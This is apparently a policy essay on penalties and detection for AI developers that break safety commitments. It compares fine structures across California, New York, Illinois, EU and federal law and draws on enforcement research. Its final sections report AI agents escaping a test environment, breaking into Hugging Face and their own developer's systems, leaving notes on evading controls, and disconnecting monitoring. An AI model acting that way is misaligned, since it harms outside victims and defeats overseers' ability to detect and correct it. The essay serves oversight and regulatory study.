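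However, fraud and pollution also differ in what they reveal about a company's managers. News of fraud shows that the managers are dishonest, and investors may wonder what else they have lied about. Many pollution violations show only that a plant exceeded a monthly limit. The size of the loss might therefore depend on dishonesty and have little to do with the victims.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides a better test because it compares different kinds of misconduct within one industry. Among British financial firms that regulators had punished, it found an average reputational loss of nearly nine times the fine. The losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, but not misconduct that harmed third parties. This makes the victim's relationship with the company a more convincing explanation, though misconduct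 toward customers may also be more dishonest on average. Karpoff and colleagues found a related pattern among accounting frauds, where the reputational loss was larger for companies that rely more on implicit contracts, meaning unwritten understandings with customers and suppliers.

Many of the breaches that matter most in frontier AI would harm outsiders. If a developer releases a model without its biological-weapons filters, most of the people at risk are not its customers. A business that uses the model to answer support emails has no reason to expect worse answers. Hugging Face was also an outsider when OpenAI's agents attacked it. For breaches like these, the pollution studies are probably the better guide, and lawmakers should assume a reputational loss close to zero and rely on the fine. Wehrly, who worked on both pollution studies, also concludes that legal penalties generally matter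 more where reputational penalties are small.

Some breaches of safety commitments affect the developer's business partners. A company that lies about its safety tests may also be lying about how it handles customers' data, and corporate customers depend heavily on its word because they can't inspect the model. Agents that a developer fails to control could damage the systems of the businesses that use them. A developer that breaks its promises may also lose researchers who are hard to replace. False statements and failures of control might therefore damage a developer's reputation more than a quietly skipped test would, although nobody has measured this.

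Customers react to what a company did and might leave in the same numbers if the fine were zero, so the ratios from these studies shouldn't be used as multipliers. A reputational loss of nine times the average fine doesn't mean that an extra $1 million in fines will cost a company another $9 million in reputation. The state might increase reputational loss more by publishing exactly what happened than by raising the fine.

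### Applying the findings to AI companies

The studies cover very few violations that resemble a broken safety framework. In the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues, 48% of the results concerned environmental offenses and another 30% concerned financial offenses, including antitrust violations. Workplace safety accounted for 7% and consumer safety for less than 1%. The paper mills are a useful comparison because their violations also harmed outsiders, but regulators could check their discharges against a numeric limit in a permit. Many commitments in AI safety frameworks depend on the developer's own judgment, and no regulator receives a monthly count of how often a developer departs from them.

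An average fine of $48,000 might have been a sizable part of what a mill saved by exceeding its pollution limit for a month, whereas a month's lead in AI can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The finding that companies watch how a regulator treats their neighbors is more likely to apply to AI developers than any particular dollar amount is. Dollar amounts are also a poor guide in a fast-growing industry, because a fine that hurts a developer this year may be trivial to it two years later. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found no significant relationship between a company's size and its legal penalties for pollution, and could explain very little of why some companies paid more than others.

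Accounting fraud is the closest model for a false safety report, since in both cases a company misleads people who rely on its statements. But a false safety report may not cause the same large market losses, because false accounts directly distort estimates of a company's value, while a false safety report may not change anyone's forecast of its sales. Investors might even welcome the news that a developer had skipped a test if it meant an earlier release. Share prices will also be an imprecise measure of the market's reaction for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

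Cartels resemble frontier AI in that a few large companies watch one another closely, and each company's gain depends on what its rivals do. But a cartel's victims are its customers, and investigators can estimate its gain by comparing prices during the cartel with prices before or after it. No similar comparison exists for a model released a month early. Punishing one member can also break up a cartel, because its members need to cooperate to break the law, whereas an AI developer can skip a test by itself.

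The mills' response to a fine had faded by more than half in the second year. Penalties for frontier developers will be rare, and if developers forget as quickly, one large fine every five years would leave long periods in which they expect no punishment. Several smaller fines over the same period might deter them better, provided each was large enough to affect their decisions.

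## How AI laws and bills set the size of fines

Legislators have set the penalty ceiling, the largest fine a law allows for one violation, in four ways. California's SB 53 uses a fixed sum per violation, the EU's AI Act uses a share of the company's turnover, and New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 uses a sum per day. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have used a share of the cost of training the model.

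The choice matters a great deal for the example developer, which has revenue of $40 billion a year. At a 25% probability of sanction, only a fine above $400 million deters it. The table shows the largest fine each measure would allow if the developer stayed in breach for 30 days. The breach counts as one violation unless the measure counts each day separately, and the model is assumed to have cost $1 billion in computing to train. Where there are two amounts, the second is for later violations.

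| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Ceiling | Largest fine for a 30-day breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Replaced in March 2026 | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million or $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million or $3 million |
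| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million or $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $100 million or $300 million |
| New York RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | $30 million or $90 million |
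| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted | $1 million a day per violation | $30 million |

Only the EU's maximum fine is above $400 million. A fine of $1.2 billion would deter the developer whenever the probability of being sanctioned was above about 8%, but only if the European Commission imposed it in full.

### Fixed sums and the counting of violations

An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million. Legislators cut the maximum to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

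New York also cut the maximum fines in its RAISE Act by 90%. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). Governor Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million, having reportedly wanted a flat $1 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The law still allows higher penalties for repeat violations than California's does (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), but lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest".

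New York's final penalty clause, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, covers the same four kinds of breach as California's. Illinois adopted New York's penalty amounts in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

With a fixed sum, the total depends on how many violations the state can prove. To deter the example developer, California would need to prove 400. New York would need about 134 if a court applied the fine for later violations to every one after the first, and would have needed about 14 under the 2025 version of its law. But skipping one test doesn't obviously produce even five violations. A prosecutor could charge the developer with breaking its framework, perhaps with making a false statement in its transparency report, and perhaps with failing to send the state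 a required document. A court would have to count each day or each customer separately to reach the hundreds, and the penalty clauses in California and New York don't define a violation that way.

Another part of New York's law suggests that judges there won't count violations by the day. Large developers must register with the state, which can fine them $1,000 for each day that their registration is missing or false, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Illinois has a similar daily fine of up to $1,000, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Because both legislatures set a daily fine for registration failures but not for breaking a safety framework, a judge could reasonably conclude that a framework breach is one violation however long it lasts. In New York, a developer that neglected its registration for three years could then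 owe slightly more than one that ignored its safety framework for the same period.

### Daily fines

RAISE Act 2.0 would settle how to count violations by fining developers for each day of each violation. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to the news site PYMNTS, so a repeat violation could cost a developer $90 million over 30 days. Regulators might also gain the power to limit a developer's computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

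These amounts are still too small to deter a breach that lasts only as long as the lead it gives the developer. The example developer's $100 million gain comes to about $3.3 million a day, so at a 25% probability of sanction the fine would have to exceed $13.3 million a day. Even if punishment were certain, a fine of $3 million a day would leave the developer with a small profit.

Daily fines work better against a breach that the developer never repairs. Suppose the company releases the model early and never runs the test, and a court agrees that the violation continues for as long as the model stays on the market. At $1 million a day, the fine passes $400 million after about 13 months, while the gain probably doesn't keep growing at the same rate, because rivals catch up. Breaches that are hard to detect also tend to last longer, so a daily fine partly makes up for the low chance of being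 penalized. It also gives a developer that discovers its own mistake a reason to fix it quickly, whereas under a fixed fine the company owes the same amount whether it repairs the breach tomorrow or next year.

However, the developer might stop a daily fine from growing without running the test. If it deletes the test from its framework the day after launch, it no longer breaks its own rules, and the violation may have lasted only a day or two. A law with daily fines therefore also needs to set a minimum standard for the framework itself.

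Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer could still rewrite its framework, but it could not drop a test that the regulations required. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. The bill is part of a broader package called the Great American AI Act, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

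The bill ordinarily caps fines at $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If the example developer skipped the test, published a false report about it and failed to hire an auditor, each breach would count separately every day, so the maximum fine after 30 days would be $90 million. Unlike New York's law, the bill does not set a higher maximum for later violations.

It would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier developers' safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors aimed this clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The effect on penalties would depend on how long a breach lasted. If a repeat offender filed a report one day late, the maximum fine would fall from $3 million under New York's law to $1 million, but for a breach that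 lasted a month it would rise to $30 million.

The bill's largest fine, up to $10 million a day, is for a developer that defies an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. Anyone who willfully violates such an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum fine is three times what the example developer gains per day from its early release, and the government would probably notice if a company ignored an order it had just received. But an order could also cover a model that the company already depends on. If that model brings in half of the developer's revenue, the developer would lose about $55 million a day in sales by obeying. The fine would then be less than a fifth of the lost sales, and the threat of prison would be the main deterrent.

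### Shares of turnover and of training cost

A ceiling based on turnover rises with the company's revenue, so legislators don't have to update it. If the example developer's revenue doubles, the EU's ceiling rises to $2.4 billion, while California's stays at $1 million. This is a major advantage in an industry where a company can grow so fast that a fixed maximum is too small to deter it by the time a court hears the first case.

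The link to growth is imperfect, because Article 101 of the AI Act uses turnover "in the preceding financial year". If the example developer earned only $15 billion the year before, the ceiling is $450 million, which deters it only if the probability of sanction is above 22%. The article doesn't specify whether the year is the one before the breach or the one before the Commission's decision. For a fast-growing developer, using the year before the decision would give a much higher ceiling.

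Turnover can also overstate the importance of AI to a company. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, so 3% of their turnover is far more than they could gain from releasing one model early. This makes deterrence easier, but it also means that a mistaken decision to fine them would do more harm.

The EU's fine also doesn't apply to every early release. If a developer launches an untested model in the United States, then runs the test before launching in Europe a month later, it has probably not broken EU law, because the Act covers models on the European market. The Commission would also have to show that skipping the test violated a duty in the Act and not just the developer's framework.

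Turnover is a poor basis for fining a company that spends heavily and sells little. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion a year of investors' money and earns $100 million. Three percent of its turnover is $3 million, so the EU's higher fixed amount of €15 million would be the maximum fine, which is about what the lab spends every two days. The penalty clauses in California and New York wouldn't apply to the lab, because its revenue is below the $500 million threshold. Yet its models may be as dangerous as anyone's, and it could have a strong motive to cut corners if its next round of investment depends on being first.

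SB 1047's formula would have worked better for this lab. The final text allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, and up to 30% for later violations. If the computing power to train the lab's model cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million, regardless of revenue. But the bill reserved these fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test without causing such harm or danger might have paid nothing under this clause.

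Another weakness of basing fines on training cost is that the developer holds most of the evidence about how much computing it used. The first text of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, used cloud prices to decide which models to cover, with the cost "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training." That may be adequate for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, but a company has a reason to choose a low estimate when the estimate sets its fine.

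A dangerous model can also be cheap to train. Developers often use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a larger one for a fraction of the original cost. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. A fine of ten percent of that cost would be $500,000, half of SB 53's maximum fine. More efficient training would also lower the fine for a model over time without making the model any safer.

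The newer bills use spending to decide which companies they cover, but not to set the fine. RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS. The FRONTIER Act's framework duties would apply to a developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The imaginary lab meets both tests, so under each bill it could face a fine of $30 million for a 30-day breach. A lab with no revenue would not need a framework under the FRONTIER Act, but it could still face fines of $1 million a day for a missing transparency report or an unreported incident.

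Lawmakers could apply the same idea to the maximum fine by setting it at a share of turnover or of annual AI spending, whichever is higher. At 3%, the maximum would be $90 million for the imaginary lab and at least $1.2 billion for the example developer. Total spending is also harder to understate than the cost of training one model, because it appears in accounts that investors and tax authorities see.

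### From the ceiling to the actual fine

The maximum fine is not mandatory. In California and New York the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but neither penalty clause explains how to measure severity. With a ceiling of $1 million, even the maximum is too small to deter the example developer. Deterrence under a $1.2 billion ceiling depends heavily on how much of the maximum the Commission imposes. At a 25% probability of sanction, the fine has to be more than a third of the maximum to deter the developer. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth, or $120 million, the probability of sanction would have to be above 83%.

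According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and respect the principles of proportionality and appropriateness. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice or to settle the Commission's concerns about a serious risk. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive."

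These factors include neither the company's gain nor the chance that it is caught, the two quantities that matter most in Becker's model. The Commission could consider them under the requirement that fines be dissuasive, because a fine smaller than the profit from a breach would not deter the company. But proportionality might favor a smaller fine. If the example developer's skipped test caused no harm and the company ran it two months later, its lawyers would argue that $400 million is out of proportion to a short, harmless lapse. A court that looked mainly at gravity and duration might agree.

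The rule on commitments can be read in more than one way. The Commission might reduce a fine because a developer signed the code of practice and mostly kept to it. It could also treat a broken commitment as making the infringement worse, since the developer knew exactly what it was supposed to do. If developers expect only reductions, signing becomes an easy way to limit future fines. Deterrence would be stronger if the Commission reduced fines only for commitments the developer had kept.

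Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a provider that withholds documents, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to test. This helps discourage developers from lying about a skipped test, because if obstruction carried a much smaller fine than the underlying breach, a developer under investigation would do better to obstruct.

A developer can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of an increase should discourage some appeals meant only to delay payment. But a developer with a $1.2 billion fine and a plausible case will probably appeal anyway, because it could save so much.

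The FRONTIER Act sets a fixed fine, rather than a maximum, for one minor violation. A large developer that operates without registering would owe $10,000 a day. This rule is easy to apply because anyone can check whether a company has registered. A fixed fine would be harder to defend for violations of a safety framework, which range from running a test a day late to releasing a model without its weapons filters.

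### The case for low ceilings

The best argument for a low ceiling is that the standards are unclear, so courts may fine an honest developer by mistake. If the risk of that is 5%, as in the earlier example, the developer's expected fine under SB 53's ceiling is at most $50,000 per release, assuming a single violation. If the fine were $1.2 billion, the expected fine would be $60 million, which is enough to encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks and delay releases needlessly.

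Under a high ceiling, a court can still impose a small fine in a doubtful case, such as a reasonable mistake, and save the largest for a developer that knowingly released a model without the safeguards it had promised. Under a $1 million ceiling, the two fines can't differ much. Legislators could also limit the higher ceiling to breaches that leave little room for interpretation, such as skipping a test that the framework names or lying about the result. Developers would still have a reason to avoid naming tests, so regulators would need to require some specific tests in every framework.

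Some developers might prefer a fixed sum because it is more predictable. A company can budget for a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53, whereas under Article 101 it has to guess where a fine will fall between zero and 3% of turnover. But the total under SB 53 is also uncertain, because nobody knows how a court will count violations. The EU could make its fines more predictable by publishing a penalty schedule with, for instance, separate ranges for late reports, skipped tests and deliberate deception. When a fine is low and predictable, though, companies can come to treat it as the price of breaking the rule, as parents in Haifa may have done when daycare centers fined them for late pickup.

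Protecting smaller companies is a weak reason for SB 53's ceiling, given the size of the companies the law covers. When legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, they also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. That change alone reduced the most a $10 million fine could take from 10% of a company's annual revenue to 2%, which dealt with most of the problem. The lower fine mainly benefits the largest companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and 0.0025% for the example developer. A ceiling set as a share of revenue protects smaller firms better, provided the minimum is low enough.

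A low ceiling also suits a law that is mainly about disclosure. The California committee's analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch", and $1 million may be plenty to make a company file a report that costs little to write. But SB 53 applies the same ceiling to filing a document late and to breaking a safety framework, and releasing a model on time can be worth hundreds of times more than that.

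Politics may explain the low amounts better than any of these arguments. The sponsors of the RAISE Act claimed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that large technology companies had spent millions lobbying against it, and Hochul obtained lower fines as part of the deal to sign it. A law with small fines still creates duties, records and an agency that knows the industry, and legislators can raise the maximum later. New York is already considering an increase in RAISE Act 2.0, before the original act has taken effect. Until a legislature raises the maximum, a developer can profit from skipping a test even after paying the largest fine allowed. At $3.3 million a day, the example developer earns back California's maximum fine in a little over seven hours.

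## Certainty of detection

If legislators won't raise a fine, the state can still try to catch more of the developers who owe it. Many criminologists would expect this to work better than a higher fine. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes his review for American policymakers, calls certainty "vastly more powerful".

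In *Deterrence*, a later book chapter, Nagin narrows the claim to the first step, the certainty of apprehension, and argues that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence. One of his examples is California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, a modest effect for such a severe threat. In Florida, young people didn't offend noticeably less once they turned 18 and faced the adult courts. But when researchers tested ways to make people pay overdue court fines, the threat of even a short time in jail worked well, because those who didn't pay were very likely to be jailed.

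Nagin adds that the certainty of being caught deters only if the consequence hurts. Better detection can't make up for a maximum penalty as low as California's, so it helps mainly under laws with higher maximums, such as the EU's.

### Certainty in Becker's model

Becker's model doesn't predict Nagin's result. In *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, Durlauf and Nagin (2009) show that, for the same expected sentence, certainty and severity deter risk-neutral offenders equally in the model, while severity deters risk-averse offenders more. A one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison, for example, has the same expected length as a certain one-year sentence. If each additional year is worse than the one before, the chance of ten years is worse than the certain year and deters more people.

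People don't seem to behave this way. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that each extra year in prison deters less than the one before. He also points to the informal consequences of getting caught. People who are arrested can lose their jobs and the respect of their friends whatever sentence follows, so the threat of these losses grows with the chance of getting caught and hardly at all with the severity of the sentence.

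Reputational loss plays the same role for a company. Suppose the example developer faces a 25% chance of both a $300 million fine and a $100 million reputational loss, for an expected loss of $100 million. Doubling the fine raises the expected loss to $175 million. Doubling the probability raises it to $200 million, because the reputational loss becomes more likely too. But companies seem to lose very little market value for harming outsiders, and when the reputational loss is zero, doubling the probability has the same effect on the expected loss as doubling the fine. A large company also has little reason to treat the second $200 million of a fine as less serious than the first. Nagin's conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to companies.

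Other features of companies favor raising the probability of punishment over raising the fine. Doubling the probability from 25% to 50% would deter the manager who skipped a test for a $2 million bonus, because her expected loss in shares would rise to $2.5 million, whereas doubling the company's fine would deter her only if the company also changed her pay. Companies can also use their lawyers and engineers to make a breach harder to find, and a bigger fine gives them a reason to spend more on hiding it.

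### Inspections and publicity

The two systematic reviews of corporate crime could not settle whether inspections work, partly because inspectors tend to visit companies they already suspect. Random selection avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared each of 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous California industries with a similar uninspected workplace in the same industry and region. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or the companies' survival.

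The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review of the same title, rates this evidence as only "moderate". The researchers didn't know which workplaces had entered the lottery and lost, so they built a comparison group, which may have differed from the selected workplaces in ways they couldn't see.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the same three researchers later followed 13,251 American workplaces with high injury rates, from which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some for inspection by a true lottery between 2001 and 2010. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries in the year of selection and the three years after. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, and the reduction among those was 4%. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. Within three years, inspectors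 also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not selected, which probably hid part of the effect. Even so, the reduction is much smaller than the 9.5% in the earlier study, and the better design makes it the more reliable estimate.

A small effect can still be worth paying for. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

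Both studies measured what happened at workplaces after an inspection, so they show little about how companies respond to a higher chance of being inspected. Some of the improvement may also have come from inspectors pointing out hazards that managers didn't know about, rather than from fear. An inspector who asks an AI developer for its test results could likewise expose an accidental breach before anyone has to punish it.

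Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how publicity about violations affected companies that inspectors had not visited. In 2009 OSHA adopted a national rule that its offices would send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever the penalties from an inspection passed $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, except that only those above it get a press release. Comparing them let Johnson separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the inspection.

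Publicity about one workplace reduced violations by 73% at others in the same sector within five kilometers. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of a single press release. In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) estimated 40 or more and called that conservative, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the finding that publicity had a large effect.

Johnson's other results suggest that managers feared what their own workers would do with similar news more than they feared inspectors. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. If managers had simply concluded that OSHA was catching more violators, workplaces in areas with weak unions should have improved as well. In terms of Becker's model, the press releases raised L more than p.

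Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the best ones are scarce and can easily find work with a rival, which may give them power similar to a union's. They would have to care about the breach to use it, though. A factory worker has an obvious interest in getting a missing guardrail replaced, while a researcher with shares in the company may profit from an early release.

There are so few frontier AI developers that an agency with a few dozen competent staff could visit each of them every month. OSHA and its state counterparts, by contrast, carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016 and reached less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversee. The AI regulator's practical problem would be access and expertise, since it would need the legal right to enter and see the records, and staff who knew which records to ask for.

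### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that better detection changes what companies do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on its system of compulsory audits. Plants with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

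Auditors often reported what the plants wanted. When independent technicians measured the pollution again, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Plants paid around 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the likely cost of taking and analyzing the samples, so some auditors had probably not measured anything. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and hardly used them.

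The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size and changed the rules for one. They assigned each plant in that group an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

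Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest at the plants that had not hired them, so the new system probably did not just attract better auditors.

The plants then polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The legal penalties had not changed. The regulator could already close a plant or cut off its electricity, and in practice it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, where most of the reduction occurred. So the experiment comes close to raising the probability of sanction while holding the punishment constant. It also fits Nagin's condition, because plant owners would dread the punishment.

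Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' power to choose and pay their auditors. The checks may have produced much of it. They argue that the parts depended on one another. A plant could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody checked the readings. And if plants could still choose, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business even with some checks in place.

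### How much misconduct stays hidden

Studies of enforcement usually can't measure how many violations the authorities missed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this for fraud at large American companies, using the fall of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, journalists, new auditors and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) closely examined Andersen's other clients, which made up about a fifth of all large public companies.

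Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the scandal, when no company could have known that Andersen's clients would face intense scrutiny. Suppose investigators found such frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients but only 1% of other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny caught no more than a third of the frauds. It may have caught fewer, since even the intense scrutiny must have missed some.

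Those percentages are invented, but the real estimate is also about a third, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. It implies that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found no difference in the quality of Andersen's audits, but if its clients were more dishonest, the true detection rate would be higher. They also had to count alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle these cases before a verdict.

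A detection rate of a third limits how much a fine can deter. The state would have to punish three out of every four detected breaches for the example developer to face a 25% probability of sanction. If it punished only half of them, the probability would be about 17% and the fine would have to exceed $600 million.

The chance of detecting a skipped safety test may be even lower than a third. Public companies must publish audited accounts, and short sellers can make a lot of money by finding a lie in them. Outsiders have much less to gain from discovering that an AI developer never ran its biological-weapons tests, and they have no equivalent accounts to search.

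### How a developer's breach comes to light

The chance of detection varies greatly among the breaches that SB 53 covers. Anyone can see when a developer releases a new model without a transparency report, and the state knows when a quarterly summary does not arrive. The detection rate for violations like these should be close to 100%, so even a modest fine may be enough to deter them.

False statements are much harder to catch. Outside researchers can test a released model and compare their results with the developer's report, but they usually test it with its filters on. If the model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, they can't tell whether the developer tested it without the filters before launch, as its framework may require. A result that differs from the developer's doesn't prove that the developer lied, because scores depend on how the tester words the questions and how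 many attempts the model gets. Outsiders probably wouldn't catch a developer that skipped a test and published a plausible report.

A regulator with the right to see internal records, such as the European Commission, could easily detect a broken safety commitment. California's Attorney General can subpoena records, but someone has to suspect a violation first. Employees are most likely to have grounds for suspicion, and whether they speak up depends a good deal on the rewards and protection the law offers them.

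A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so a heavy penalty for failing to report gives it another reason not to monitor its models closely, unless the law requires such monitoring.

Victims have the strongest motive to find out what happened, but they can only report harm they have noticed. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, there is no victim to complain.

### The attack on Hugging Face

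In the most important case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activity that led to the breach started in May. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

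By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents found another vulnerability in a machine underneath their test environment.

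Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, though accounts of how OpenAI discovered its own role differ slightly. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI before the company realized that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's version gives more credit to its own staff. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk the company gave at a security conference, OpenAI investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It realized that it was behind the attack only when it heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

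This was fast by the standards of corporate misconduct, but Hugging Face is a technology company and was unusually well equipped to investigate an intrusion. A hospital or a small business might have noticed nothing, or blamed ordinary criminals. Even Hugging Face could see only that it was under attack. Identifying the company responsible, and which of its promises it might have broken, required OpenAI's records.

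OpenAI had evidence of a problem earlier. The Iowa Attorney General's letter, relying on press reports, describes notes that an agent had left in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how to get around the company's controls. Some earlier tests had ended with monitoring systems disconnected. OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Better records would not have helped much without more capacity to review them.

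Other incidents came to light afterwards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes unauthorized access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only OpenAI could have produced that count, and the state says the company has refused to give details of all the incidents. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI's monitoring may have missed others, as it missed the attack on Hugging Face for several days.

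Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did. Something similar happened with Arthur Andersen's clients, when one scandal prompted people to look and they found problems that had gone unnoticed or unreported. No one can calculate a detection rate from the AI cases, because each company decided for itself how hard to search and what to publish. But the cases do suggest that outsiders had been seeing only a small part of what went wrong.

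### Training and internal use

An unreleased model is especially hard for outsiders to monitor. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company kept in-house carried out most of the attack. CyberScoop reported that only a small number of employees used the model and that OpenAI didn't intend to release it. Customers therefore had no chance to notice odd behavior, and outside researchers couldn't have tested the model.

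SB 53's transparency reports cover only released models, so the public might never have read about this unreleased one. The state might not have learned much more from the quarterly summaries of internal risks, because the developer writes them and could easily leave out an attack that took less than a week.

The attack didn't trigger a duty to report under California's law either, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. With a duty to monitor, developers would gain much less by not looking for incidents. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover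 the break-in at Hugging Face but probably not the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself. The break-in at OpenAI may be the better warning, because the secrets the agents could read included credentials for the company's own security monitoring. Agents with that kind of access might be able to interfere with evidence that investigators would need.

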